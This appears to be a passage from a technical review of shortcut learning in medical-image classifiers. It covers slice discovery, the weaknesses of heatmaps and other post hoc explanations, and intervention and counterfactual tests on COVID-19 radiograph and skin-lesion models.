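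Checking slices by hand takes time, but an algorithm can reduce the work by choosing which cases a person labels. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried this on systematic errors that language models make when they classify comments as toxic. An annotator labels whether a few errors belong to the same slice, and the algorithm then selects the cases whose membership is most uncertain for the annotator to label next. On several slices, this achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the membership labels. The same approach might reduce the number of radiographs an expert has to check for drains, but the experiment used only text and slices that people had already defined.

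### When a better model is worse for most patients

Slices also make it harder to choose between models. Developers normally pick the model with the best test score and assume that it will also be the best elsewhere. This tends to be true on average, since models that are more accurate on data from the original source are usually more accurate on data from a new source too. Some researchers have taken this pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are uncommon.

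Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) challenged that conclusion in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The MIT team trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest radiographs to detect whether an image had an abnormal finding. They then tested the models on 71,433 radiographs from a fifth collection, from Beth Israel. The correlation between accuracy on the original collections and accuracy at Beth Israel was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

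They then searched for a subset of the Beth Israel images on which the relationship was reversed. Their algorithm, OODSelect, starts from a table that records which models classified which images correctly. It gives each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

corr(original accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

The first term is the correlation across models. The second penalises any departure from the chosen subset size S, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Most weights end up close to 0 or 1, so they define a subset.

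With 55,000 images, or 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the original collections tended to do worse on these images. The researchers selected the images using some of the models and tested the result on others, so the reversal was not limited to the models used in the search. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one. This suggests that the algorithm was not simply collecting difficult or mislabelled cases.

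MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* says that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. A correlation of −0.60 describes a tendency across 1,800 models and doesn't measure how much accuracy the patients lose. For example, if a new model were 1 percentage point worse on 77% of images and 10 points better on the other 23%, its overall accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points. A hospital might reasonably choose that model, depending on who the patients in each group were.

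The selected patients are also hard to describe. The algorithm chose them because they reversed the correlation, and they make up most of the dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disease of the lining around the lungs) and on patients with an enlarged central chest. One pleural label was only slightly more common in the subset (68%) than in the full dataset (61%). The reversal could come from a shortcut or from differences in how hospitals label their images, and OODSelect cannot distinguish between the two.

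The size of such subsets varies. In another test, the researchers found a clear reversal in up to about 40% of tissue images from a hospital left out of training. In a collection of drawings and photographs of everyday objects, they found it in only 6%.

### Predicting mutations within one tumour grade

Slicing by a known clinical variable is less ambitious than an automatic search, but its results are easier to interpret. Doctors normally use laboratory tests to identify a tumour's mutations and receptors. Many groups have trained models to predict these *biomarkers* from images of stained tissue, which would be faster and cheaper. Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues at the University of Warwick examined such models in a 2026 study of 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* contains their exchange with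 the referees and many of the results.

The main variable was tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look. Mutations in the gene TP53 are more common in high-grade breast tumours. A model that recognised only the grade would therefore predict TP53 mutations better than chance, just as the model in the two-hospital example predicted pneumonia from the tag. Comparing patients within a single grade removes that advantage.

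In breast cancer, the AUROC for TP53 was 0.84 across all grades, but about 0.73 when the team trained and tested separate models within each grade. They repeated the analysis in 717 White patients to check whether ethnic differences could explain the drop. In this group, the AUROC for the oestrogen receptor, which helps doctors decide on hormone treatment, fell from 0.85 overall to 0.66 in grade 1 tumours.

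The models for single grades had fewer training cases, which may account for some of the loss. The endometrial cancer results avoid this problem because the researchers tested the same TP53 model on different sets of patients. Its AUROC fell from 0.83 on all tumours to 0.77 on high-grade ones. In a second collection of patients, where TP53 mutations had a different relationship with grade, it scored 0.61 on all tumours and 0.53 on high-grade ones. Another TP53 model scored 0.70 on high-grade tumours in the first collection and 0.36, worse than chance, in the second. The researchers attribute this to the changed relationship with grade, but grade hardly varies among high-grade tumours, so other features of the tissue or a small sample must have contributed.

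After a referee asked whether the problem was specific to the models in the study, the team added TITAN, a foundation model trained on 330,000 tissue slides with pathology reports. They found the same pattern, including when they trained one network to predict several biomarkers together.

Grade is a real property of the tumour that a mutation may help to cause, so it is not a spurious cue in the same sense as a hospital tag. Comparing tumours within one grade can therefore also remove some of the mutation's effect on the tissue. The lower scores show that the models are worse at separating tumours with and without the mutation when both have the same grade, a distinction doctors need to choose a treatment. In colorectal cancer, for example, BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability, a fault in DNA repair. Drugs that block BRAF treat the first, and immunotherapy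 works well against the second. A model that confuses them could have a high AUROC and still lead a doctor to choose the wrong drug.

The study also compared the models with a prediction based on grade alone. According to the University of Warwick's press release *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the models scored just over 80% on certain biomarkers, compared with around 75% for grade alone. The release calls these figures accuracy, but they are probably AUROCs, the measure the study used. Pathologists already record the grade, so the models added only about five points on those tasks, far less than their margin over chance.

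## Do heatmaps and other explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

Slicing can show which patients a model fails on, but often not why. Many developers therefore turn to *post hoc explanations*, which are calculations on a finished model meant to show what its predictions depend on. The most familiar kind is a heatmap laid over the image. A heatmap that highlights the hospital tag in the corner of a radiograph suggests that the model relies on a shortcut. In many published successes, though, the researchers already knew or suspected the cue. An engineer who receives a finished model from someone else usually doesn't know which cue to suspect.

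### How three kinds of explanation work

An *attribution map* gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the output. The simplest version uses the gradient. If F_k(x) is the model's score for class k on image x, the map is

M(x) = |∇ₓ F_k(x)|

The gradient measures, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. It can miss a cue once the score has levelled off. Suppose a pneumonia score depends only on the brightness t of a hospital tag. The score equals 2t until t reaches 0.5, then stays at 1. At full brightness (t = 1), a small change in t doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0 even though the tag determined the whole score.

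*Integrated gradients* deals with this by starting from a baseline image x̄, often completely black, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real image:

M(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂F_k(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 1 and the tag gets full credit. Because of the factor (x − x̄), any pixel identical to the baseline scores 0, however much the model relies on it.

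Several other methods build on the gradient. SmoothGrad averages it over many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while calculating backwards through the network. Grad-CAM combines the gradient with the activations of a late layer, which produces a coarser map.

A *concept activation vector* represents something that a person can name, such as a hospital tag. The tester collects images with tags and images without, runs both sets through the network, and records the embedding h at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets, and its weights form a vector v that points from "no tag" towards "tag". The sensitivity of class k to the concept on image x is

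S(x) = ∇ₕ F_k(h(x)) · v

If S(x) is positive, moving the embedding slightly towards "tag" would raise the score for class k. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) computes S(x) for many images of the class. The TCAV score is the fraction of those images with a positive S(x), so if S(x) is positive for 90 of 100 pneumonia images, the score is 0.9.

*Influence ranking* looks for the training cases that most affected a prediction. The influence of training case xᵢ on test case xₜ is

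I(xₜ, xᵢ) = −∇_θ L(xₜ, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θ L(xᵢ, θ)

Here L is the loss on a single case, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula estimates, without retraining the model, how the loss on the test case would change if the training case had slightly more weight. A large negative value means the training case helped the model fit the test case. If the most influential cases for a pneumonia prediction all carry the same hospital tag, a tester has reason to suspect a shortcut.

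All three methods depend on what the tester chooses to examine. An attribution map can highlight a tag only on an image that has one. TCAV tests only the concepts someone has thought of, and influence ranking is likely to rank tagged training images highly only if the test image also has a tag.

### Models with a planted cue

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested the three approaches on deliberately faulty models. The models sorted hand radiographs into five stages of bone development, knee radiographs into five grades of arthritis, or photographs of dogs into ten breeds. As a cue, the researchers added a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of one class, which was the pre-puberty class in the bone-age task.

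To make sure that a model really used a cue c, they defined a *spurious score* for the class j that the cue accompanied:

spurious score = P(model predicts j once c is added | model predicted another class before)

A model counted as spurious if this score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

They compared attribution maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They took four measurements:

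- *Known cue:* the spurious model's map of an image with the cue, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. High values are good.
- *Normal model against ideal:* the normal model's map of an image with the cue, compared with the same ideal map. High values are bad, because this model does not use the cue.
- *False alarm:* the two models' maps of an image with the cue, compared with each other. High values are bad.
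- *Unknown cue:* the two models' maps of an image without the cue, compared with each other. High values mean that a tester who sees only such images would have little reason to suspect the spurious model.

The results for the hospital tag were as follows, with bone age first and knee second in each cell:

| Method | Known cue | Normal model against ideal | False alarm | Unknown cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
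| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.56 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.32 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.39 / 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.47 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.66 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. With SmoothGrad on the knee images, similarity to the ideal map was 0.49 for the spurious model and 0.48 for the normal model. On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient map was closer to the ideal (0.76) than the spurious model's (0.71).

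Guided backpropagation does best at detecting a known cue but worst on false alarms. A 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps barely change when the upper layers of a network are reset to random values, so the maps show the structure of the image more than the reasoning of the model.

The scores for an unknown cue are harder to interpret. All methods except guided backpropagation scored between 0.32 and 0.39, so the spurious and normal models' maps looked fairly different even on images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue. That conclusion is reasonable for a tester who has no normal model for comparison. But maps from two normal models may also differ, so the scores alone do not show how much of the difference comes from the shortcut.

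The heatmaps failed to reveal the blurred-background shortcut even when the researchers knew what to look for. The known-cue scores were between 0.13 and 0.31 on the two medical tasks.

TCAV did better on false alarms and did not wrongly flag the normal models. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but it had trouble detecting reliance on the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models.

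For influence ranking, the researchers trained a simpler linear model to imitate each network, because influence estimates for deep networks can be inaccurate. When the test image had the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also had it for spurious models than for normal ones. But spurious models also scored better on a common quality check, the share of top-ranked images from the same class as the test image. A tester who relied on that check could trust the spurious model more than the normal one.

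### What people did with the explanations

The same study asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious cues. The participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

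| Explanation | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, people who saw an explanation gave it a 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. The explanations made them less certain, but not enough to reject the model. People who saw influence rankings also gave the normal model a 3, so their doubt had little to do with the fault.

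In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images of birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. It classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, and the attribution maps highlighted the background. They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. For a dog-breed model that relied on backgrounds, the median ratings were 2 with gradient maps, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model.

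Most participants noticed that the spurious model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. They were much more decisive about models with other bugs, such as wrong training labels, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong, which is often not possible when a model relies on a shortcut.

Both studies used dog breeds, which most people can judge to some extent. Radiologists might be better at spotting an odd heatmap on a radiograph, but neither study tested this.

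### Do the explanations contain a signal that people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than these results suggest. They also criticised the similarity measures, because in a test with simple shapes the known-cue measure gave 1.00 for ideal heatmaps and 0.97 for pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues had reported values close to 0 for pairs of random images, so the scale seems to depend heavily on the images and on how researchers prepare the maps.

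Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human tester with a classifier. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell the two kinds apart. Then they tested it on new images and the remaining 60 models. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is chance.

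| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.72 |

Most surprisingly, on the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier still identified the spurious models at least 98% of the time from heatmaps of images that did not contain the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it. The researchers could see nothing in these heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

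This is good evidence that a shortcut can leave traces in explanations even where the cue is absent, but it does not give developers a way to find an unknown shortcut in a hospital model. The researchers trained the classifier on 140 models they had already sorted into spurious and normal, using the same cue it later had to detect. The results do not show whether a classifier trained on squares would recognise a model that relies on stripes. A positive result also does not identify the cue. Simple computer-generated shapes vary far less than radiographs, so the traces may be much harder to detect in practice.

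### Maps that follow the image instead of the model

A larger experiment on heatmaps has since confirmed the problem with false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark in a fixed position. In the second, half the photographs of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the label. In the third, no photographs had it.

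The networks from the first condition had learned a shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 when the watermark predicted the animal but 0.79 when it did not. The networks from the second condition scored 0.89 either way. Useful heatmaps ought to differ between the two groups.

The heatmaps hardly revealed whether a network had been trained with an informative watermark. With five attribution methods, the watermarked area received about twice the image's average importance, regardless of how the network had been trained. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained only 2% to 3%. The area received the most importance from networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no neural network, produced similar maps.

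Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly respond to bright or sharply outlined parts of the image. They also recoded the photographs so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones, without changing the picture. After the recoding, the watermark lowered the importance that two of the methods assigned to its area. The same happened with integrated gradients for networks that had seen watermarks in training. The factor (x − x̄) may be responsible, since the recoding brings bright pixels closer to a baseline of zero.

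In the experiment's first condition, a missing watermark was as informative as a visible one because it suggested a cat. A map that reflected this would have highlighted the spot where the watermark would have been, but the importance there was only about average.

The study used everyday photographs. It also ignored whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, and maps that keep this distinction might do somewhat better. The difference between informative and uninformative watermarks was tiny but statistically reliable. This fits Cardozo and colleagues' finding that a classifier can detect signals too faint for a person to see.

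### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

Nobody knows exactly what a model relied on when it read a real chest radiograph, so researchers often compare its heatmaps with areas marked by radiologists. Saporta, Gui and colleagues did this for seven attribution methods and ten findings in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021). Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others outlined it independently to show how well radiologists agree.

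The researchers measured overlap as intersection over union, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. They also measured the hit rate, the share of images in which the map's highest point falls inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average it was about a quarter worse than the radiologists on overlap and 29% worse on hit rate. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For two findings, atelectasis (partial lung collapse) and consolidation, Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists'.

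The result for support devices, which include tubes and lines, is the most relevant to shortcuts. The model recognised these devices with an AUROC of 0.97, but the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only 36% of the images, even though the device was what the model was meant to find. If a pneumothorax model relied on chest drains, its heatmap might therefore highlight another area, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the drain played no part.

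Saporta and colleagues note that a poor match between a heatmap and experts' judgment may be the fault of either the model or the heatmap. A good match shows that the heatmap looks plausible, but not that it reflects what the model relied on. *MedicalPatchNet* discusses a thought experiment in which one explanation method for a fracture detector highlights the markers that show left and right, and another highlights the bones. A radiologist would find the second more convincing, even if the model actually relied on the markers.

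### Choosing which cases to look at

An accurate heatmap can't reveal a shortcut if the tester never opens an image that shows it. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, showed this with a model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from the training data. On test sentences with that word, the model's accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

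The fault was easy to see in an explanation of an affected sentence, but fewer than 3.3% of sentences were affected. At a rate of 3.3%, a tester would have to read about 90 randomly chosen explanations to have a 95% chance of seeing one for an affected sentence. User studies therefore make explanations look more useful than they are when they show participants only affected cases.

One response is to summarise many maps together. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the importance within each recognisable region of an image and collects the results in a table. In its experiments, this exposed cues that appeared in only a small share of images. The approach depends on software that can separate the cue from its surroundings, which is not always possible. When Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and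 treats them as candidate concepts, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Another response is to look for the cue in the training images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that had learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch. Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch on a misclassified test image because that image did not contain it. The paper's method traced the prediction back to individual pixels in the training images, where the patch stood out. This removes one of the main obstacles to finding an unknown cue, but someone still has to recognise the highlighted pixels as a problem.

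*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) provides the most encouraging recent result. It searches the explanations of many recordings for recurring sounds. The researchers planted five cues, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The search clearly identified three of the four, but the fourth, wind, showed up only as a continuous sound. There were no false alarms on models without a shortcut. The researchers did not have to specify which sounds to look for, so this result is an exception to the negative findings. But the test was small, and its cues were sounds that a listener can name, which may not be possible for a difference between two scanners.

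### Confirming a cue that the team already suspects

For images, explanations have the best support as a way to check a visible cue that the team already suspects, which is a much narrower use than finding unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues recommend this use only when the image contains the cue and the map explains the class that the cue accompanies. In the two-hospital example, the team would map the pneumonia score on an image with hospital A's tag. For TCAV, the team has to define the tag as a concept and test it against the pneumonia class. For influence ranking, it has to start from a test image that carries the tag.

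Clark and colleagues' results weaken even this recommendation for heatmaps, because a heatmap may highlight a bright tag whether or not the model uses it. TCAV raised fewer false alarms, and its users were the only group to succeed in the user study, but these results come from a few planted cues. If either method fails to detect a cue, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores it.

A team that can name the cue can also test for it more directly. Adebayo and colleagues established which of their own models were spurious by adding the cue to images and counting how often the prediction changed, rather than by using explanations.

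## How can a tester show that the model uses a suspected cue?

The most direct evidence comes from an intervention, in which the tester alters the suspected cue in an image, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how much the model's output changes. In the two-hospital example, pasting hospital A's tag onto a radiograph from hospital B would raise the tag-reading model's score from 0.05 to 0.40, even though the lungs are the same.

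Comparing existing radiographs from A and B cannot settle the question, because they differ in their patients and scanners as well as their tags.

### Measuring the effect of an edit

Pasting a tag into an image may leave a visible border or cover part of the image, and either may change the network's output. The tester therefore also makes control edits, such as pasting patches of the same size from random places, and checks whether pasting the tag changes the output more than the control edits do.

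Testers often measure the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's predicted probability of disease. Log odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log odds of 4.6 to 99%. This scale shows changes that are hard to see in the probability itself when it is close to 0 or 1.

Suppose the tester makes n control edits, and r of them move the output further than the cue did. The empirical p-value is

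p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

A tester can estimate how often an arbitrary edit would have an effect as large as editing the cue by making control edits of the same size. If none of 1,000 control edits has an effect that large, the p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

Sometimes the tester can add the suspected cue to the patient's skin instead of editing the image. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington (DeGrave, 2024), describes such a test of a skin-cancer classifier approved for use in Europe. Investigators applied gentian violet, a dye that surgeons use to mark skin, and compared the classifier's outputs before and after. The comparison showed that the classifier relied partly on the dye.

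### COVID-19 radiographs from separate collections

The fullest example of an intervention test on radiographs concerns networks that detect COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that such networks were highly accurate on chest radiographs. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (preprint 2020; *Nature Machine Intelligence* 2021), examined how these networks worked. DeGrave's thesis expands the study with more networks and tests.

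Many of the published models were trained on two combined collections, one with COVID-19 cases and one without. The researchers reproduced this design in Dataset I. It combined 408 radiographs from journal figures and websites, 312 of them COVID-19 cases, with 112,120 radiographs from the NIH, none of which showed COVID-19. A model that recognised only which collection an image came from would have an AUROC above 0.999 on these data.

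Dataset II was meant to be fairer, because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. However, the 96,270 negative images came from one hospital and the 1,596 positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

The main network scored 0.992 on new images from Dataset I but 0.76 on Dataset II. When the researchers trained it on Dataset II instead, it scored 0.995 in internal testing and 0.70 on Dataset I. The first model's margin over chance (0.5) fell by about half, from 0.492 to 0.26, and the second model's fell by about 60%.

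The team trained its own networks using the published designs. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team eventually audited hundreds of models because randomness in training can produce different models from the same instructions. The results are therefore strong evidence against the common method of building these detectors, but they do not prove what any particular published model relied on.

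### Ruling out other explanations

Performance can drop at a new hospital for other reasons, so the researchers tested several. One possibility was that the network was too complex and had picked up accidental patterns, but two simpler models generalised no better. Six further networks, three of them designed for COVID-19, scored at least 0.95 internally but only 0.57 to 0.80 externally.

The main network had learned to predict COVID-19 and 14 other chest findings together. Training it on COVID-19 alone did not close the gap.

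The gap could also have arisen because the label meant different things in the two datasets. Radiographs in journals tend to show disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient's lungs can look normal. The team therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. A model trained with these labels scored 0.973 internally and 0.74 externally, so most of the gap remained.

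DeGrave also reports results for a model trained on Dataset III, which took positive and negative cases from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. Dataset III had 4,682 images, about a twentieth as many as Dataset II, but the model trained on it scored an AUROC of 0.80 on Dataset I, compared with 0.70 for the model trained on Dataset II. Its internal AUROC was 0.79, so with fewer shortcuts available, the internal test no longer overstated how well the model would do elsewhere.

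### From heatmaps to swapped markers

These comparisons suggest that the model uses shortcuts, but they do not identify the cues. The researchers first used heatmaps to find candidates. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also laterality markers, arrows printed on journal images, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. To check the maps, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each of 100 images with pixels from an average COVID-19 radiograph. This changed the model's output more than replacing random pixels did.

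They then trained a CycleGAN, a system that learns to convert images of one kind into another without needing matched pairs. One network, G, turns negative radiographs into positive-looking ones, and another, F, does the reverse. Two further networks, the discriminators, try to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes G and F to make realistic images. A further penalty discourages unnecessary changes by requiring an image to survive the round trip:

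L_cycle = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

Here x is a negative image and y a positive one. E is the average over images, and the bars denote the sum of the differences between pixels.

The CycleGAN made lungs more opaque or less opaque, and lung opacity is a real sign of COVID-19. It also added and removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the borders. When the researchers gave the generated images to their COVID-19 classifiers, the AUROC against the original labels fell from about 0.99 to between 0.11 and 0.14. The edits had therefore changed most of what the classifiers used. But each edit altered several things at once, and the CycleGAN had learned from the two collections, not from the classifiers, so the result could not show that a classifier used any one of the changes.

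To isolate the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative radiograph:

| Image | Log odds before | Log odds after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, given the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | −5.63 |
| Negative, given the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | +13.85 |

The predicted probability for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. For the positive image, it remained at nearly 99%, so the marker was influential but not the only basis for the prediction. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. Judging by the p-values, none of these patches had a larger effect than the marker in the positive image, and only four did in the negative one.

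One pair could be unusual, so the expanded study repeated the swap on 20 randomly chosen radiographs with markers. In all 20, the marker had a larger effect than the average random patch, which is good evidence that the model used the markers. A random patch usually contains no lettering, so a marker from another image of the same class would have been a stricter control. It would have separated the effect of the marker's style from the effect of new text being present.

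The team also tested shoulder position, which tended to be at the upper edge of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. Copying the shoulder region of a negative image into its top corners raised the log odds of COVID-19 by about 6.5, again far more than most random patches did. The edited image was anatomically odd, but so were the controls. The effect held in a further sample of 20 images.

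An intervention on a finished model does not show how a retrained model will behave. DeGrave and colleagues trained new models on images cropped to their central 75%, which removed the text at the edges, but external performance did not improve. Their explanation is that the images contained many redundant shortcuts, so a model without the text could use others. Redundancy can also cause an intervention test to miss a shortcut. If a model can identify the hospital from either the tag or the scanner's texture, changing the tag alone may have little effect.

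### Cues that survive external validation

Like the chest drain, some cues keep the same relationship with the disease from one hospital to the next. The four collections in the COVID-19 study contained one cue whose relationship reversed and another whose relationship stayed the same:

| | Dataset I, negative collection | Dataset I, mostly positive collection | Dataset II, negative collection | Dataset II, positive collection |
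|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam entered from the front | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| Female patients | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |

Images taken with the beam entering from the front were less likely to be COVID-19-positive in Dataset I but much more likely to be positive in Dataset II, so a model that had learned this cue from one dataset would do worse on the other. Men were overrepresented among the positive cases in both datasets, so a model that inferred the patient's sex would gain a small advantage in both internal and external tests. Some differences in how patients were positioned also appeared in both datasets.

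DeGrave concludes that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, because about half of it disappeared on external data and shortcuts that still worked there probably explained part of the rest. This is plausible, but nobody measured how much those shortcuts contributed, and an AUROC can't be divided neatly into shares for each cue. Testers need an intervention to find a cue that behaves the same in every dataset.

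### How a generator makes a counterfactual image

Swapping works for a marker with clear edges, but many cues, such as skin texture or the overall tint of a photograph, are difficult to cut out and paste. For these cues, a tester can use a *counterfactual image*, a realistic altered version of a real image that shows what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The CycleGAN produced such images without using the classifier, but other generators use it to decide what to change.

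Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful*, counterfactuals for retinal images, used a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many small steps. To make a healthy retina look diseased, the researchers added noise to the photograph until it was halfway to pure noise, then ran the process backwards. At each step, three influences shaped the result:

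- The diffusion model moved the image towards a realistic retina.
- The classifier's gradient moved it towards the chosen diagnosis.
- A penalty on the distance from the original kept the patient's blood vessels and other structures in place.

An ordinary classifier is a poor guide for changing an image because its gradients often do not correspond to recognisable signs of disease. Following them can change the output while the picture looks much the same. A robust classifier, trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs, has more meaningful gradients but is less accurate. Ilanchezian and colleagues combined the two by adjusting the robust classifier's gradient to stay close in direction to the ordinary classifier's.

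In tests, experts could not distinguish the generated colour photographs of the retina from real ones, but they could identify generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance. The method improved on an earlier one that had made diseased retinas look healthy by covering the damage with unnatural blood vessels.

The changes must look realistic because clinicians cannot interpret a change they do not recognise. For debugging, they must also reflect the model under test, but with the combined gradient, some of the visible changes may come from the robust classifier instead. A tester would need to test the suspected change separately on the ordinary classifier before concluding that this classifier uses the cue.

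### Dermatologists judge the generated images

DeGrave's thesis also describes how computer scientists and dermatologists audited five skin-lesion classifiers. Two, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, came from smartphone apps. DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, and the fifth was a smaller reconstruction of a competition winner. The classifiers' task was to distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it.

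The team used 20,260 photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows structures below the skin's surface, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. They trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and photograph type. Each generator produced two versions of a real image, one that was classified as benign and one that was classified as malignant. Comparing these two versions with each other avoids mistaking a general side effect of the generator for a cue.

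The researchers kept only images that produced the intended classifications and that two dermatologists had visually checked for artefacts and passed. This left 92 clinical photographs and 100 dermatoscope photographs, each with a pair of generated versions for every classifier. The same dermatologists then judged the pairs independently, blind and in random order, saying which version looked more like a melanoma and how the two differed. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the team turned those descriptions into a list of options for the rest. The dermatologists could still add new terms, so the audit was not limited to cues suspected beforehand.

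The main differences were as follows:

| Difference | Direction of the effect | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope photographs | A sign dermatologists use |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | A sign dermatologists use |
| Irregular pigment network | Malignant for three classifiers on dermatoscope photographs | A sign dermatologists use |
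| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varied | Possible sign of sun damage, but not in established guidelines |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually benign on dermatoscope photographs, sometimes malignant on clinical ones | May reveal where on the body the lesion is |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Varied | Probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant on clinical photographs | Unclear |

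All five classifiers therefore used some valid signs alongside doubtful ones. The dermatologists generally agreed with every classifier except ModelDerm about which version of a lesion looked more malignant, so a check of overall agreement would have missed many of the doubtful cues. ModelDerm was an exception because its developers had not trained it on dermatoscope photographs.

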